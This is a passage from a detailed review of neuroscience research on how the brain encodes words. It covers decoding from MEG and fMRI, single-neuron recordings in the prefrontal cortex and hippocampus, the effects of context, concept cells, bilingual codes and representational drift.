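Simple linear programs barely beat chance on single occurrences of a word, scoring about 6% on the best recordings. The new program, a deep neural network, reached up to 37%. It processes the recordings of a whole sentence together, so some of its success with a word may come from the responses to neighbouring words. Its output is still far from readable text. For example, it turned "Sherlock Holmes sat up with a whistle" into "Sherlock Holmes stretched up on the wall".

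When d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged the program's predictions over several occurrences of a word, accuracy roughly doubled in most datasets. In one dataset, where three people had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, accuracy came close to 80% with only eight predictions per word. These occurrences came mostly from different sentences, so the brain's responses to a word must have something in common across sentences.

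d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that noise in the recordings is the main limit on decoding. That may be right, but the gain from averaging can't establish it, since averaging would also remove real differences between the brain's responses. One of their own comparisons suggests that some of the differences are real. With the 50 most frequent words in two of the datasets, averaging over different sentences heard or read by one person helped more than averaging over different people who met the same sentence. A likely reason is that a sentence affects different people's responses in similar ways, so averaging over people leaves its effect in place.

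Researchers have since recorded single listeners for much longer. *LibriBrain* (2025) contains more than 50 hours of MEG from one person. *LibriBrain100* (Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues, 2026) extended this to about 80 hours, mostly of Sherlock Holmes audiobooks, and added about 40 minutes from each of 32 other people. Its test uses 50 words and again counts a word as decoded if it ranks in the top ten, so chance is 20%. For the main listener, the program averaged 47% on single occurrences across four kinds of speech. The 37% reported by d'Ascoli and colleagues came from a harder test, with 250 words and chance at 4%.

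Yang and Duan (2026), in *Technical Report on RUNE*, then raised the figure to 64%, and much of the gain came from changes unrelated to the brain data. Fixing two errors in the published code added about 7 points. Changing only the last step, in which the program turns its processed brain signals into a ranking of words, added about 4 more. The usual method picks the words whose embeddings are closest to the prediction, and it never put "we" or "she" in the top ten, even when the listener was hearing them. But each of these words tended to score higher when the listener heard it than at other times, so the signals did contain information about both, even though other words kept outranking them. When Yang and Duan trained a new final step on the same signals, six words that the usual method never got right reached the top ten on 68% to 83% of their occurrences, although accuracy on the other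 words dropped somewhat.

The 64% figure calls for caution because it comes from one listener's recordings, and Yang and Duan used feedback from the test data when they chose their system. The system ranked the right word first only about 12% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. D'Ascoli and colleagues got 20% with their own recordings and a 50-word vocabulary, so attempts to identify the exact word from a single occurrence still usually fail.

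### How far people share their responses

Suppes and colleagues found early signs that one person's responses resemble another's. Using templates from one man's EEG, they identified 16 of another man's 35 test waves, when five would be expected by chance. In a larger study, *Invariance between subjects of brain wave representations of language* (1999), Suppes, Han and colleagues had each volunteer read or hear 48 sentences about European geography ten times. They averaged one group's responses into templates and another group's into test waves. They correctly matched 90% of the sentences that volunteers read and 27% of those they heard, against 2% by chance. They had no clear explanation for the difference between reading and listening. One possibility is that readers saw the words one at a time, with the same timing as in the spoken sentence, and that this timing alone produced a distinctive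 series of visual responses in everyone.

Training a decoder on one person can also help it decode others. Mantegna and colleagues raised accuracy for the other 32 people by about 15 percentage points by adding the main listener's 80 hours to the training data. Cutting those people's own training data to about ten minutes each reduced accuracy only slightly. Just and colleagues could likewise label one person's responses to nouns with a program trained only on other people. However, the network of d'Ascoli and colleagues contains a component fitted to each individual, so it can't decode a newcomer without some recordings from that person. In *Generalization of Linguistic Representations Across Low- and High-Variability Speech Perception Regimes*, a conference abstract on the same MEG data, Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues (2026) call generalization across speakers, materials and listeners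 "possible, but not trivial".

The similarities among words could also be the same in two people's brains even if the response patterns themselves differ. Graves, Levinson and colleagues (2024), in *An inclusive multivariate approach to neural localization of language components*, tested for this with 192 words. Twenty people saw each word three times in an fMRI scanner and judged whether it was familiar. For each small sphere of 123 voxels across the whole cortex, the researchers averaged each person's three responses to a word and calculated how much the responses to each pair of words differed. They then correlated each person's table of differences with the average table of the other 19 people, and call the result representational fidelity.

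They used this method to map the areas where people agree about which words are alike, but they set a lenient threshold to include every area that might matter for language. Their measure shows less about how closely one person's responses repeat. They describe fidelity as similarity that reproduces across repetitions, but they averaged the three repetitions before comparing anything, so a person whose responses varied a lot between presentations could still agree well with the group.

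Botch and Finn, in *Neural representations of concrete concepts enable identification of individuals*, compared each person's brain responses across different stories. Earlier studies had found that responses to concrete words, such as "bread", are more alike across people than responses to abstract words. Abstract words might evoke a consistent response in each person that differs from other people's, or they might not evoke a consistent response in anyone. Botch and Finn used fMRI recordings of 45 people who had each listened to four stories, each about 7 to 14 minutes long. For each person and story, they estimated how each part of the cortex responds as the words become more concrete or more abstract. They then checked whether a person's results from different stories matched, and whether they matched each other better than they matched other people's results.

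Botch and Finn found that each person's brain responses to concrete concepts were reliable across stories and distinctive enough to identify that person. Responses to abstract concepts varied both within and between people. They measured a general dimension of meaning and clusters of related words (such as food words), so their results do not show how closely the response to any single word repeats.

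The difference between concrete and abstract words still matters for interpreting the fMRI studies of single nouns. Mitchell and Just both used only names of physical objects, and responses to those words probably repeat best. Many theories hold that people learn abstract concepts mainly through language, so one would most expect people to think in words when they think about abstract things. But abstract words had the least stable responses in these recordings, perhaps because their meanings vary more with context.

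Each voxel pools the activity of many cells, so none of this conflicts with Aydede's view that two people are very unlikely to share physically identical symbols.

### What successful decoding leaves open

Successful decoding on new recordings shows that the brain's response to a word repeats well enough for a program to use, but it is less clear what that response represents. In *Does the brain represent words?*, Gauthier and Ivanova (2018) argue that decoding studies claim far too much when they call the pattern evoked by a word its "semantic representation". Embeddings capture many things about a word, including how common it is, its grammar and its relations to other words, so researchers who predict embeddings from brain activity could equally claim to have decoded grammar. In Gauthier and Ivanova's view, saying what a pattern represents also requires explaining how the brain produces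 it and what other processes use it for.

The researchers reanalysed fMRI recordings of people who had read 384 sentences. They used seven language models trained for very different tasks, such as translating English into French, matching sentences to pictures, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each model turns a sentence into a list of numbers suited to its task. For each model, the researchers trained a program to predict these lists from the brain recordings, then ranked all 384 sentences by how well they fitted each prediction. Guessing would put the right sentence at an average rank of 192. The programs did better than this for six of the seven models (the exception rated whether a text was positive or negative), and the best averaged a rank of about 100. The four best programs did not differ reliably, although their models had learned different tasks.

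The volunteers were not translating into French while they read, so the brain activity must reflect something the models have in common. The decoding scores do not show what that is. Gauthier and Ivanova do not deny that responses to language repeat, but they object to drawing conclusions from this about what the brain represents or uses.

They suggest three improvements. Researchers could test models that specify a mechanism, as Kendrick Kay and colleagues did for vision in 2008 with filters like those known to exist in the early visual cortex. They could also divide the features of a text into separate sets, such as visual, grammatical and semantic ones, and see which set predicts activity in which area. Finally, they could measure how much of an area's response a model explains. This requires encoding models, which predict brain activity from features of the text, rather than decoders,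 which do the reverse. Comparing the result with a noise ceiling, the most any model could explain given the noise in the data, shows how much remains to be explained.

Gauthier and Roger Levy took up part of this programme in *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language* (2019), which compared a wide range of models and examined which of their contents made decoding succeed. Later decoding researchers have accepted much of the criticism. d'Ascoli and colleagues say that their program is too complex to show how meaning separates from grammar and sensory features in the brain, and that encoding models may suit that question better. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) similarly distinguishes studies of representation, which explain why a decoder might plausibly recover a given feature of language, from tests on new data, which establish only how well a particular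 system recovers it.

A decoder's mistakes suggest what it relies on. When people heard or read "night", the top guesses of the program that d'Ascoli and colleagues built were "night", "evening", "hour", "week" and "bed", which suggests that it relied on meaning. But when people read French, a long word such as "décidément" tended to come out as another long word with an unrelated meaning. In nearly all the datasets, wrong guesses matched the true word's length more often than chance, more so for reading than for listening. A simple program can also predict an English word's length fairly well from its embedding alone (a correlation of 0.71), so someone who decodes embeddings may be decoding a concept, a word form or a mixture of the two.

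If the brain's response to a word reflected only the concept, it would be poor evidence that people think in English. In 1997, Suppes and colleagues tried to separate a word's sound from its other properties. They asked three men to read "to", "too" and "two", or "here" and "hear", and say them silently. If the brain waves reflected only sound, words that sound the same should have produced indistinguishable waves. The waves did differ, but the difference was barely statistically significant. The words are also spelled differently, so the difference could come from spelling as easily as from meaning.

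## How a word's neural code changes with its context

"Rose" has the same sound and spelling in "he picked the rose" and "he finally rose", but it names a flower in the first and is the past tense of "rise" in the second. Neurons that respond to sound or spelling should respond the same way in both sentences, while neurons that respond to meaning should respond differently. A researcher who expected "rose" to have a single neural code might mistake that difference for instability.

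Even when "rose" means the flower, it calls up somewhat different thoughts when the rose is in a vase, on wallpaper or in need of water. If people think in words, the rest of the brain must still be able to treat these uses as one word, so part of the neural response should stay constant while other parts change. Recordings from outside the skull pool too many cells to separate the two, so the best evidence comes from electrodes inside the skull.

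### Prefrontal cells and the meanings of heard words

Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, recorded from 13 people who were awake for surgery to implant a deep brain stimulator. Before the surgeons placed the stimulator, the researchers briefly lowered fine electrodes into the left prefrontal cortex. They used tungsten electrodes in ten people and Neuropixels, thin silicon probes with hundreds of contacts, in the other three. They recorded 287 units, each a series of electrical pulses that they could attribute to one cell. The left prefrontal cortex contains parts of the language network and of other networks, so the cells did not necessarily belong to the language network.

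The participants listened to about 130 sentences containing about 460 different words. The researchers gave each word a static embedding, which is the same list of numbers wherever the word occurs, and a program sorted the words into nine domains of meaning: actions, states, objects, food, animals, nature, people and family, names, and relations in space and time. The researchers measured each cell's firing between 100 and 500 milliseconds after a word began. In 48 of the 287 units, the firing for at least one domain differed from the firing for the rest. One cell might respond to food words, for example, and another to words for objects. Most of these cells responded to a single domain.

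A decoder using the selective cells together picked the right domain for 36% of words that were not in its training data, against 11% for guessing. Three participants also heard short stories in a different style. A decoder trained only on the sentences picked the right domain for 28% of the story words, using just nine cells. The cells' preferences therefore carried over to new material, but the domains are too broad to distinguish "carrots" from "cake", since both belong to "food".

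Each word had one static embedding, so "rose" would fall in the same domain in both of its uses, and the decoding scores cannot show whether the cells told the two uses apart. Jamali and colleagues tested this with homophones, words that sound alike but differ in meaning, such as "sun" and "son". In the 115 cells with suitable data, the responses to "son" and "sun" differed more than the responses to "son" and "dad", which sound different but belong to the same domain, so the cells did not simply respond to sound. The difference may not come entirely from the words themselves, however, because "son" and "dad" also tend to occur in similar sentences, and the activity could partly reflect what the listener had already heard.

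The researchers also played seven participants the words of the sentences in random order, as in "to pirate with in bike took is one". They scored each cell's selectivity from 0, for equal responses to all domains, to 1, for responses to only one. For nine cells that had been selective during the sentences, average selectivity fell from 0.34 to 0.19. In the Neuropixels recordings, it fell from 0.39 to 0.29. Average firing rates hardly changed, which makes it less likely that people had simply stopped listening to the word lists.

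Jamali and colleagues take the fall in selectivity as a sign that context strongly affects the cells. It probably does, but the size of the effect is uncertain because nine cells is a small sample. The researchers also chose these cells for their high selectivity during the sentences, so some will have been included partly by luck. Those cells' scores would tend to fall in any second test, even one that also used sentences.

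The decoder also did better on words that were easier to predict from the words before them, as estimated by a language model. It got 26% of the most predictable words right but only 10% of the least predictable, which is no better than guessing. A listener who hears "she fed the baby some" already expects food, so the decoder may have partly picked up the sentence's meaning rather than the response to the word that completed it. The cells were just as selective when the researchers used only content words that were not next to each other, so overlap between neighbouring words does not fully explain their selectivity.

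### Static and contextual embeddings

Unlike static embeddings, the newer contextual embeddings can represent "rose" differently in "he picked the rose" and "he finally rose". If the brain's response to a word also changes with the sentence, contextual embeddings should predict that response better.

In *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language*, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues tested this with electrodes on the surface of the brain, over the inferior frontal gyrus, a classic language area in the frontal lobe. They turned the response to each word of a spoken story into a list of numbers, which they call a brain embedding. They then fitted a rule to predict brain embeddings from a language model's embeddings, and tested it on words left out of the training data. Such a rule could succeed just by treating "monkey" like a similar word in the training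 data, such as "baboon". They checked for this and found that their predictions were more accurate than copying the most similar training word. Contextual embeddings matched the brain's arrangement of words better than static ones did.

Goldstein and colleagues conclude that this language area represents words as continuous lists of numbers and not as the symbols of traditional linguistics. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. A contextual embedding of "rose" contains information about the words before it, and the brain may still be responding to those words when "rose" arrives. Contextual embeddings could therefore predict brain activity better than embeddings that ignore context, even if the response to "rose" itself never changed. A continuous code can also mark which word occurred, as it did in Elman's simulations.

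*Context free and context-dependent conceptual representation in the brain* reports an experiment that used pairs of words instead of sentences. People judged whether the two words in each pair were related. When they found no link, their brain activity patterns reflected the words' ordinary meanings. When they did find a link, the researchers could no longer detect those ordinary meanings. In the left lateral frontal cortex and the angular gyrus, an area where the parietal and temporal lobes meet, the response to the second word instead reflected its meaning in light of the first. In a hypothetical trial where "bank" followed "river", the pattern for "bank" would be closer to the pattern for "shore" than to the one for "loan".

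### Adding up the surrounding words

Much of the recent work has studied the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is essential for forming new memories and lies outside the language network. Surgeons often place electrodes there in patients with epilepsy. In work published in 2026, Melissa Franch and colleagues recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons while patients listened to stories. The University of Oxford's *The neural code for semantics during language comprehension* explains their idea that the brain might represent meaning as language models do, with a pattern across many units instead of one unit per meaning. Individual neurons responded to words from several unrelated categories, but the pattern across all of them reflected what a word meant.

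Words with similar meanings produced similar patterns, but only when the researchers measured similarity with contextual embeddings. Words with closer static embeddings had more distant patterns. Jamali and colleagues, however, found a modest positive relation between static embeddings and the activity of prefrontal cells (a correlation of 0.17). The two groups recorded in different areas and used different methods, and it is hard to say which difference explains the disagreement.

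In their preprint *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, Kalman Katlowitz and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Franch, suggest that the neural response to a word in context is a weighted sum. The sum combines the word's context-free response with the context-free responses to the words that bear on its meaning. They borrowed the idea from attention, the step in a language model that determines how much each earlier word contributes to the representation of the current one.

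Suppose neuron A fires mostly for words about plants and neuron B mostly for words about movement. The word "rose" is ambiguous and produces 5 pulses from each neuron when heard alone. "Garden" produces 9 from A and 1 from B, and "balloon" produces 1 from A and 9 from B. The table shows the response to "rose" at the end of four phrases, calculated as a weighted average in which "rose" has a weight of 0.6 and the earlier words share the other 0.4.

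| What the person hears | Weight of "garden" | Weight of "balloon" | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the garden rose" | 0.4 | none | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| "the balloon rose" | none | 0.4 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| "over the garden the balloon rose", equal weights | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| "over the garden the balloon rose", more weight on "balloon" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

In the first row, neuron A's response is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6. A cell that compared A with B could distinguish the flower "rose" in the first phrase from the verb in the second. The last two rows show the effect of the weights. With equal weights, "garden" and "balloon" cancel out and "rose" stays ambiguous. Giving more weight to "balloon", the thing that rises, makes it clear that "rose" is a verb.

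"Rose" adds 3 pulses from each neuron in every row, although an experimenter who compared the first two rows would report that its code had changed. On this account, explaining why the brain's response to a word varies requires the word to have a stable response of its own. That stable response comes close to meeting Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement that a word make roughly the same contribution to every sentence. It does not meet their stricter condition that the parts of a thought be physically present, because nobody can pick out the 3 within the 6.6.

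Katlowitz and colleagues found that responses in the hippocampus fitted such a sum, and that the weights on the surrounding words correlated with a language model's attention weights. They also found cells whose firing depended on a word's position in its clause. The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, who reviewed the preprint in *Open reviews* (2026), was generally persuaded but seriously worried about temporal autocorrelation, the tendency of things close together in time to be alike. Neighbouring words in a story have related meanings, so a model that includes the previous words might predict the response to "rose" better even if the brain computed no such sum.

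Nastase was partly concerned about the statistical comparison. The researchers compared their results with shuffled data, in which the word order was scrambled. Scrambling destroys the similarity between neighbouring words, and this alone could make the effect look stronger in the real data. Nastase recommended shuffling in blocks or shifting the whole series in time, which would keep neighbours together. He also noted that some of the effects were small, and that "linguistic" would be a better term than "semantic" because word position is not a matter of meaning. By August 2026 the work was titled *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*.

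The correlation with attention weights is harder to explain away, because a language model can give the most weight to words that are not the nearest. Even so, a sum that fits the data does not show that the brain stores a context-free response for each word and adds these responses up. The sum may only be a good summary of some other process.

*Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) reports evidence that the effect of context on a neuron's firing depends on the current word. Yan, Hayden and their colleagues recorded 498 hippocampal neurons in 15 patients who listened to six stories, 7,346 words in all. They compared three models of each neuron. The first used only the current word. The second also let the preceding words raise or lower the neuron's firing, but by the same amount whatever the current word was. The third let the effect of the preceding words depend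 on the current word. The third model did best with nearly every length of context they tried, and about a quarter of the neurons showed a response to meaning only in that model. The weighted sum can fit this result if the weights depend on how the words are related. With fixed weights, "garden" would add the same 3.6 pulses to neuron A's response to "rose", "wall" or "party".

Yan and Hayden also compared each neuron's preferences in different stories. In all 15 patients, these preferences differed more between stories than between random halves of one story. The difference did not grow with the time between stories, so slow change in the recordings or the cells is an unlikely explanation. However, the similarities between words were partly preserved. When two stories shared a set of nouns, nouns that evoked similar patterns in one story tended to do so in the other, with an average correlation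 of 0.21, compared with zero for mismatched words. Noise limits how high this correlation can go, but 0.21 is too low to show that the similarities stay the same.

Yan and Hayden also found that when a noun occurred several times, neural responses to it differed more if the contexts differed more. This result is weaker than it sounds because they measured context by the same neurons' firing during the preceding words. If that firing changes slowly, two occurrences with similar activity beforehand will have similar activity at the noun, whatever the words mean.

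Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue from the success of language models that patterns shaped by context and spread over many units can handle the way natural language depends on context, which rule-based systems of symbols never could. This is hard to dispute as an account of how to build a system that handles language, but it does not settle whether the brain also has something that recurs with each use of a word. The weighted sum is also a context-driven account, and it includes such a recurring item.

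### The same meaning in two languages

Bilingual people allow a cleaner test, since "earth" and "tierra" have the same meaning but sound very different. Xinyuan Yan's team recorded from the hippocampus of four people who had learned both English and Spanish by about age five and used both daily. The participants listened to matched stories and podcasts for about two hours in each language, read short phrases aloud and held unscripted conversations. The results appeared in *Cell*, and Yan describes them in *The tower that never fell* (2026).

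Only a few percent of neurons responded similarly to a word and its translation, firing strongly for both "friends" and "amigos" and weakly for both "and" and "y". For most neurons, the kinds of English words that made them fire had little relation to the kinds of Spanish words that did.

Across the whole population, however, the distances between words were similar in the two languages. If two English words had similar patterns, their Spanish translations did as well. Yan explains this as a rotation, which changes the patterns but preserves the distances between them. Suppose that two neurons respond to "rose" with 3 and 1 pulses more than their average rates, and to "tulip" with 2 and 1 more. Rotating these points by a quarter turn gives "rosa" 1 below average and 3 above, and "tulipán" 1 below and 2 above. The first neuron now fires less than usual for flowers instead of more, but the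 two words are still 1 apart. Because the patterns change, a rule for reading out English words would fail on Spanish ones.

Yan takes this to mean that the brain stores concepts in a form that belongs to no language, and that words are only a way to reach them. The shared arrangement supports part of this, since something about the meanings is the same in both languages. But separate codes for English and Spanish words would also have similar arrangements if each reflected what the words mean, because roses and tulips are alike in any language. Nearly the same neurons took part in both languages, which makes entirely separate stores less likely. The rotation means that the activity also carries information about which language the person is hearing, which is the more useful finding for someone who holds that people think in English or in Spanish. The results come from four people and two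 related languages.

A word's neural code may also differ between speaking and listening. The preprint *Mirror manifolds* reports recordings from hippocampal neurons while patients talked with healthy partners. The word "hand" has the same general meaning whoever says it, but it refers to a different hand depending on the speaker. The neurons carried information about the meanings of both spoken and heard words, in codes that partly overlapped. *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models* describes cells in the frontal and temporal cortex that responded to grammar and meaning as people spoke, and their responses also varied with the sentence. Inner speech is probably more like speaking than listening, so a code found in listeners may not be the one used when people talk silently to themselves.

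### Cells whose responses stay the same

A long line of work on concept cells contrasts with these findings. Concept cells are neurons in the medial temporal lobe (the hippocampus and its neighbours, including the amygdala) that respond to one person, place or thing however it is presented. A concept cell for Luke Skywalker, for example, responds whether the patient sees or hears the cue. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the story in which a person appears changes the response.

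Researchers recorded 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients. In each session they chose two people or places that at least one neuron had already responded to, and wrote two stories about each. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls around Christmas, runs into the actor Jackie Chan, and gets a compliment on a colourful shirt. The patients saw the stories with pictures and then retold them from memory, 10 to 15 times.

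While the patients were learning the stories, 33 units responded more to one of the two identities. Only one responded differently to the two stories about its preferred identity. During recall, the researchers could follow 22 of the 33 units, and none of these responded differently to the two stories. Many of them began firing before the patient spoke the name, when nothing on the screen showed that person. The researchers found no sign that the other 704 units responded to a particular person in a particular story.

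Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, so Rey and colleagues also tested for equivalence, meaning that the responses are close enough to count as the same. They were equivalent in at least 95% of cases. The researchers also trained decoders on every unit they had recorded, not just the responsive ones. The decoders identified the person or place in 84% of trials but the story in only 46%, when guessing would give 50% for each.

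A much larger study reached a similar result with a different kind of context. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients. On each trial, patients saw a question such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?", then two pictures, and chose the picture that best answered the question. Of the 597 neurons that responded differently to different pictures, 524 showed no overall effect of the question. One neuron, for example, fired for a picture of a biscuit whichever question the patient was answering.

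The question activated 200 neurons, 73 of which were also among the 597. One fired at every picture as long as the patient was judging which was older. Only 50 neurons responded to a specific combination of picture and question, such as a train when the question was about brightness. So mostly different cells represented the picture and the question. Over the experiment, the firing of picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, came to predict the firing of question neurons in the hippocampus about 40 milliseconds later. Bausch and colleagues suggest that the brain joins an item to its context by activating both sets of cells together. The response to the biscuit could then stay intact in every context, whereas in a weighted sum the same cells carry a mixture of the word and its surroundings.

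Both studies used pictures. The most instructive case of stability in language comes from a study of reading. Doris Dijksterhuis and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus of 22 patients, according to PsyPost's *Concept cells and pronouns*. In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024), they report that cells selective for a particular noun became active again when the patient read a pronoun that referred to it. For instance, a cell that responds to "Anna" would respond again to "she" in the next sentence if "she" meant Anna.

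Whether this code counts as stable depends on what it is taken to represent. "She" means Anna in one story and an aunt in another, and different cells become active in each case. The response is therefore a very unstable code for the word "she" but a stable code for Anna, even though "she" and "Anna" have no letters in common.

### How both sets of results can be true

The simplest explanation for the conflict is that the experiments varied different things. Rey and colleagues changed the story around Jackie Chan, but the second story gave patients no reason to take his picture to mean something else. The meaning of a word such as "bank" or "rose", however, depends partly on the words around it, so neurons that respond to meaning have to respond differently when those words change.

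Yan and Hayden suggest that the task also matters. In studies of concept cells, participants are presented with a few items many times, often one at a time, which favours neurons that respond strongly to one thing. Speech contains thousands of words, each lasting a fraction of a second, and the brain would need a great many cells to keep separate ones for each word. Yan and Hayden place concept cells on a continuum with the broadly responsive cells in their own study. A simulated population of only concept cells did not reproduce the arrangement of meanings they had found in real neurons.

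The way the studies selected cells adds to the difference. Rey and colleagues and Bausch and colleagues screened for people or pictures that already made some neuron fire strongly. The studies of heard speech used whatever cells the electrodes picked up, and analysed each cell's weak responses to many words as well as its strong ones. A cell could respond reliably to the item that excites it most while its weaker responses to other items changed from story to story.

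These explanations leave some disagreement. Rey and colleagues could not tell from all their neurons together which story the patient was in, and concluded that human hippocampal neurons do not give one item different codes in different contexts. Yan and Hayden think that they do, for words. Yan and Hayden's results might reflect activity that lingers from one word to the next, while Rey and colleagues used only two short stories per person or place. None of these studies recorded the same cells during both a picture task and continuous speech, which would test the question directly.

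### Words or concepts

The stable responses are mostly to concepts. Of the 33 units that preferred an identity in the story task, 31 also responded clearly to it when patients looked at pictures. Bausch and colleagues used no words for their items. Cells like these are therefore poor evidence that people think in English.

Concept cells don't behave quite like symbols for single concepts either. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, a 2026 review, shows a hippocampal neuron that responded both to pictures of an aeroplane and to the actor Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*. When experimenters repeatedly pair a picture that makes a neuron fire with one that does not, the neuron can start responding to both within hours. If the aeroplane neuron were a symbol, a thinker would have trouble using it to reason about aeroplanes without also reasoning about Nielsen.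 A group of neurons could avoid this problem, because other cells in the group would respond to only one of the two.

Jamali and colleagues leave open whether the prefrontal cells they recorded would respond to pictures or written words. The homophone test makes it unlikely that these cells simply code sound, but "son" and "sun" are different words and express different concepts, so the cells could be coding either. It is also unclear whether the brain embeddings of Goldstein and colleagues reflect words or concepts, because their participants only heard speech.

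Hippocampal neurons do carry some information about sound. Puffay, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Single neuron encoding of acoustic and linguistic information in the human hippocampus*, analysed recordings from ten patients listening to six stories. Some neurons mainly followed the loudness of the speech, and they responded early and briefly. Others followed features such as how surprising a word was or its contextual embedding, and they responded later and for longer. Loudness is very different from word form, however, and the researchers did not test whether any neuron responds to the particular sounds that make up "rose".

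The best sign of a language-specific code at this level is therefore the difference between English and Spanish in Yan's recordings, which occurs in an area known mainly for its role in memory. Whether that activity has anything to do with thinking is a separate question. *Large language models reveal the neural tracking of linguistic context* reports that when three patients heard two people talking at once, a language model's embeddings predicted brain responses better for the voice the patients were attending to, so attention strengthens the response. But the response can occur without attention or even consciousness. Katlowitz, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus*, played speech to patients under general anaesthesia and found that hippocampal neurons still carried information about the words' meanings.

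## Whether neural codes last over weeks and months

A person who learned the word "rose" at four may still use it at eighty. If she thinks in words, her brain has to treat all those occurrences as the same word. Most of the experiments described so far recorded people for a few hours, which is too short to show whether a neural code lasts. The brain's response to an unchanged item can shift gradually over days to months, which neuroscientists call representational drift. A code that repeats well within one session could therefore be unrecognisable months later.

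### Telling drift from noise

Two recordings of the same item always differ somewhat because the measurements are noisy. To find out whether the code has also drifted, researchers compare the correlations between sessions separated by different lengths of time. If only noise varies, sessions thirty weeks apart correlate as well as sessions one week apart. Drift accumulates, so it lowers the correlation as the gap grows.

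Suppose noise alone would reduce the correlation between any two sessions to 0.50, and the code also drifts, so that each week's code correlates at 0.95 with the previous week's. If the weekly changes are unrelated, these correlations multiply. After 10 weeks, the code correlates with its starting point at 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, and the measured correlation is 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. After 30 weeks, the measured correlation is 0.11. Averaging over more presentations would reduce the noise but not the drift, so even noise-free measurements 30 weeks apart would correlate at only 0.21.

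The test misses changes that do not accumulate. If the response to "rose" varies from day to day around a fixed average, the correlation drops by the same amount at every gap, as it does with noise. The correlation can also fall with longer gaps even if the code stays the same, because electrodes can settle into the tissue and volunteers can get bored with the scanner.

### Drift in mice

The best evidence for drift comes from mice, because researchers can film the same neurons through a microscope for weeks. The neurons in these mice make a protein that glows when the cell is active.

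In 2017, Driscoll and colleagues recorded neurons in the parietal cortex of mice over many days as the mice ran through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. The neurons tended to fire at particular places along the maze, and these preferred places shifted over days, although the mice had already learned the task almost perfectly. A decoder trained on one day's activity did worse on more distant days. According to *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, this kind of drift occurs in brain areas that an animal needs for a task, long after the animal has learned the task.

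The amount of drift seems to depend on what the animal sees. Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, filmed neurons in the first cortical area that handles vision once a week for five to seven weeks, while mice watched moving stripes and a 30-second movie of natural scenes. For each neuron, they took the correlation between its responses to repeats within a session, subtracted the correlation between sessions, and divided the result by the sum of the two correlations. This index is 0 for a perfectly stable neuron. If the correlation is 0.6 within a session and 0.3 between sessions, the index is 0.3 / 0.9, or 0.33.

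Responses to the film drifted much more than responses to the stripes, even in neurons that responded to both. Some neurons gradually stopped responding to one moment of the film and started responding to another. With the stripes, 96% of the neurons tuned to a particular orientation moved their preference by at most one step in the sequence of 12. This coarse measure may have hidden slower changes. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* reports that responses to moving stripes also became less alike over a month of frequent recordings.

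Drift also occurs beyond a few specialised areas. In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) tracked more than 110,000 neurons over 47 days as mice ran through a figure-eight maze, and report drift in areas for vision, touch, movement and navigation.

### Drift in people looking at pictures

In *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, Roth and Merriam (2023) looked for drift in fMRI recordings of eight people. Each person had viewed thousands of photographs of everyday scenes in 30 or more sessions over many months. Each session used different photographs, so they could not compare responses to the same one. For each session, they fitted a model that predicts a voxel's response from the orientation and fineness of the lines in its part of the picture. They tested each session's model on the data from every other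 session.

In all eight people, predictions from one session to another got worse as the number of sessions between them increased. The correlation between accuracy and this gap was a modest −0.17. Predictions from one session to the next stayed about as accurate throughout the study, so the drift did not come from worsening data. Most of it came from slow changes in each voxel's average response. When Roth and Merriam subtracted that average from each session, accuracy no longer depended on the gap.

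Some voxels' averages rose while others fell, so the overall activity pattern for a photograph also became less like the earlier one. But the similarities among the patterns for different photographs lasted. For each session, Roth and Merriam used responses reconstructed from the models to make a table of how much the responses to different photographs differed. Tables from distant sessions matched as closely as tables from neighbouring ones. The similarities can be stable while the patterns change because, if a voxel's response rises by the same amount for every photograph, the differences between its responses to them stay the same.

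Recordings of single neurons support the same conclusion. *Representational drift under spontaneous activity* (2025) analyses data in which the patterns evoked by the same item in different sessions correlated at only about 0.4, but the agreement between the sessions' similarity tables hardly depended on how far apart the sessions were.

Roth and Merriam could not identify the cause of the drift. They suggest that volunteers may have grown less alert as they got used to the scanner, that the volunteers' memory task may have changed their responses, or that neural activity may change at random.

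The same eight people's scans also show drift in areas of the medial temporal lobe that respond to what objects mean, including part of the hippocampus and two neighbouring strips of cortex. The photographs showed 80 kinds of object, such as cats, cakes and books, and these areas responded more similarly to objects whose names had similar embeddings. Over about eight months, the response to each kind of object became less like the response at the start. But the similarities between responses matched the similarities between embeddings as well as before, so the responses changed while keeping their relation to the objects' meanings.

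Some of this change may be learning. In the parahippocampal cortex, one of the two strips, objects that had appeared alongside similar things in the first half of a session evoked more similar responses in the second half. For example, if cakes and books had both appeared with cats, the responses to cakes and books became more alike. Responses also drifted fastest in this area.

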